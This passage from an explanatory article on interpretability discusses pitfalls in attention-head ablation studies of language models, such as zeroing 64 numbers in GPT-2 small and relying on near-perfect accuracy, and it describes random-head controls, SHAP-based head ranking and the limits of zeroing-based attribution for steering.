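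Even a simple ablation can go wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined head ablation in GPT-2 small, where each layer combines the outputs of its 12 heads into 768 numbers. A common implementation zeroes 64 of these numbers after this step, which removes a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Measuring accuracy can also miss a head's effect if accuracy is close to perfect, because the head can affect the model's confidence without changing any answers. The paper recommends comparing the chosen heads with random heads and with others from the same layer, on data not used to choose them.

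*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random controls in this way. It trains a separate classifier to predict from attention patterns whether a language model's next token will be correct, then ranks the heads by the classifier's SHAP values. It zeroes heads with high, low and near-zero values, up to 800 at a time, and compares the results with zeroing the same number of random heads. Zeroing heads is essential because the SHAP values explain the classifier rather than the language model. A head's pattern might show that a question is difficult without affecting the answer, just as a heart signal can show which patient a recording comes from.

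### Where language models are easier to study

Anyone with a language model's weights can change one attention head and rerun the same prompt with everything else identical. With a closed model, outsiders can usually change only the prompt. Studying a language model's heads also doesn't require inferring anything about a brain from a detector, because the model is itself the object of study.

Realistic changes are also easier to make in text than in brain recordings. A person can replace "trolley" with "tram" and read the result to check that it still makes sense, but nobody can write a plausible EEG channel by hand. Researchers can therefore test an attribution with ordinary edits, which avoid the broken sentences that masking creates.

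The impossibility theorem about small changes to an input applies to the output of a neuron or head if the rest of the model is flexible enough, but it does not apply directly to words, which cannot vary continuously. An attribution based on zeroing a head therefore does not show the effect of strengthening it by 10%, which is the kind of change people make to steer a model's behaviour. Running the model once more with the head strengthened would show that effect for a given prompt.
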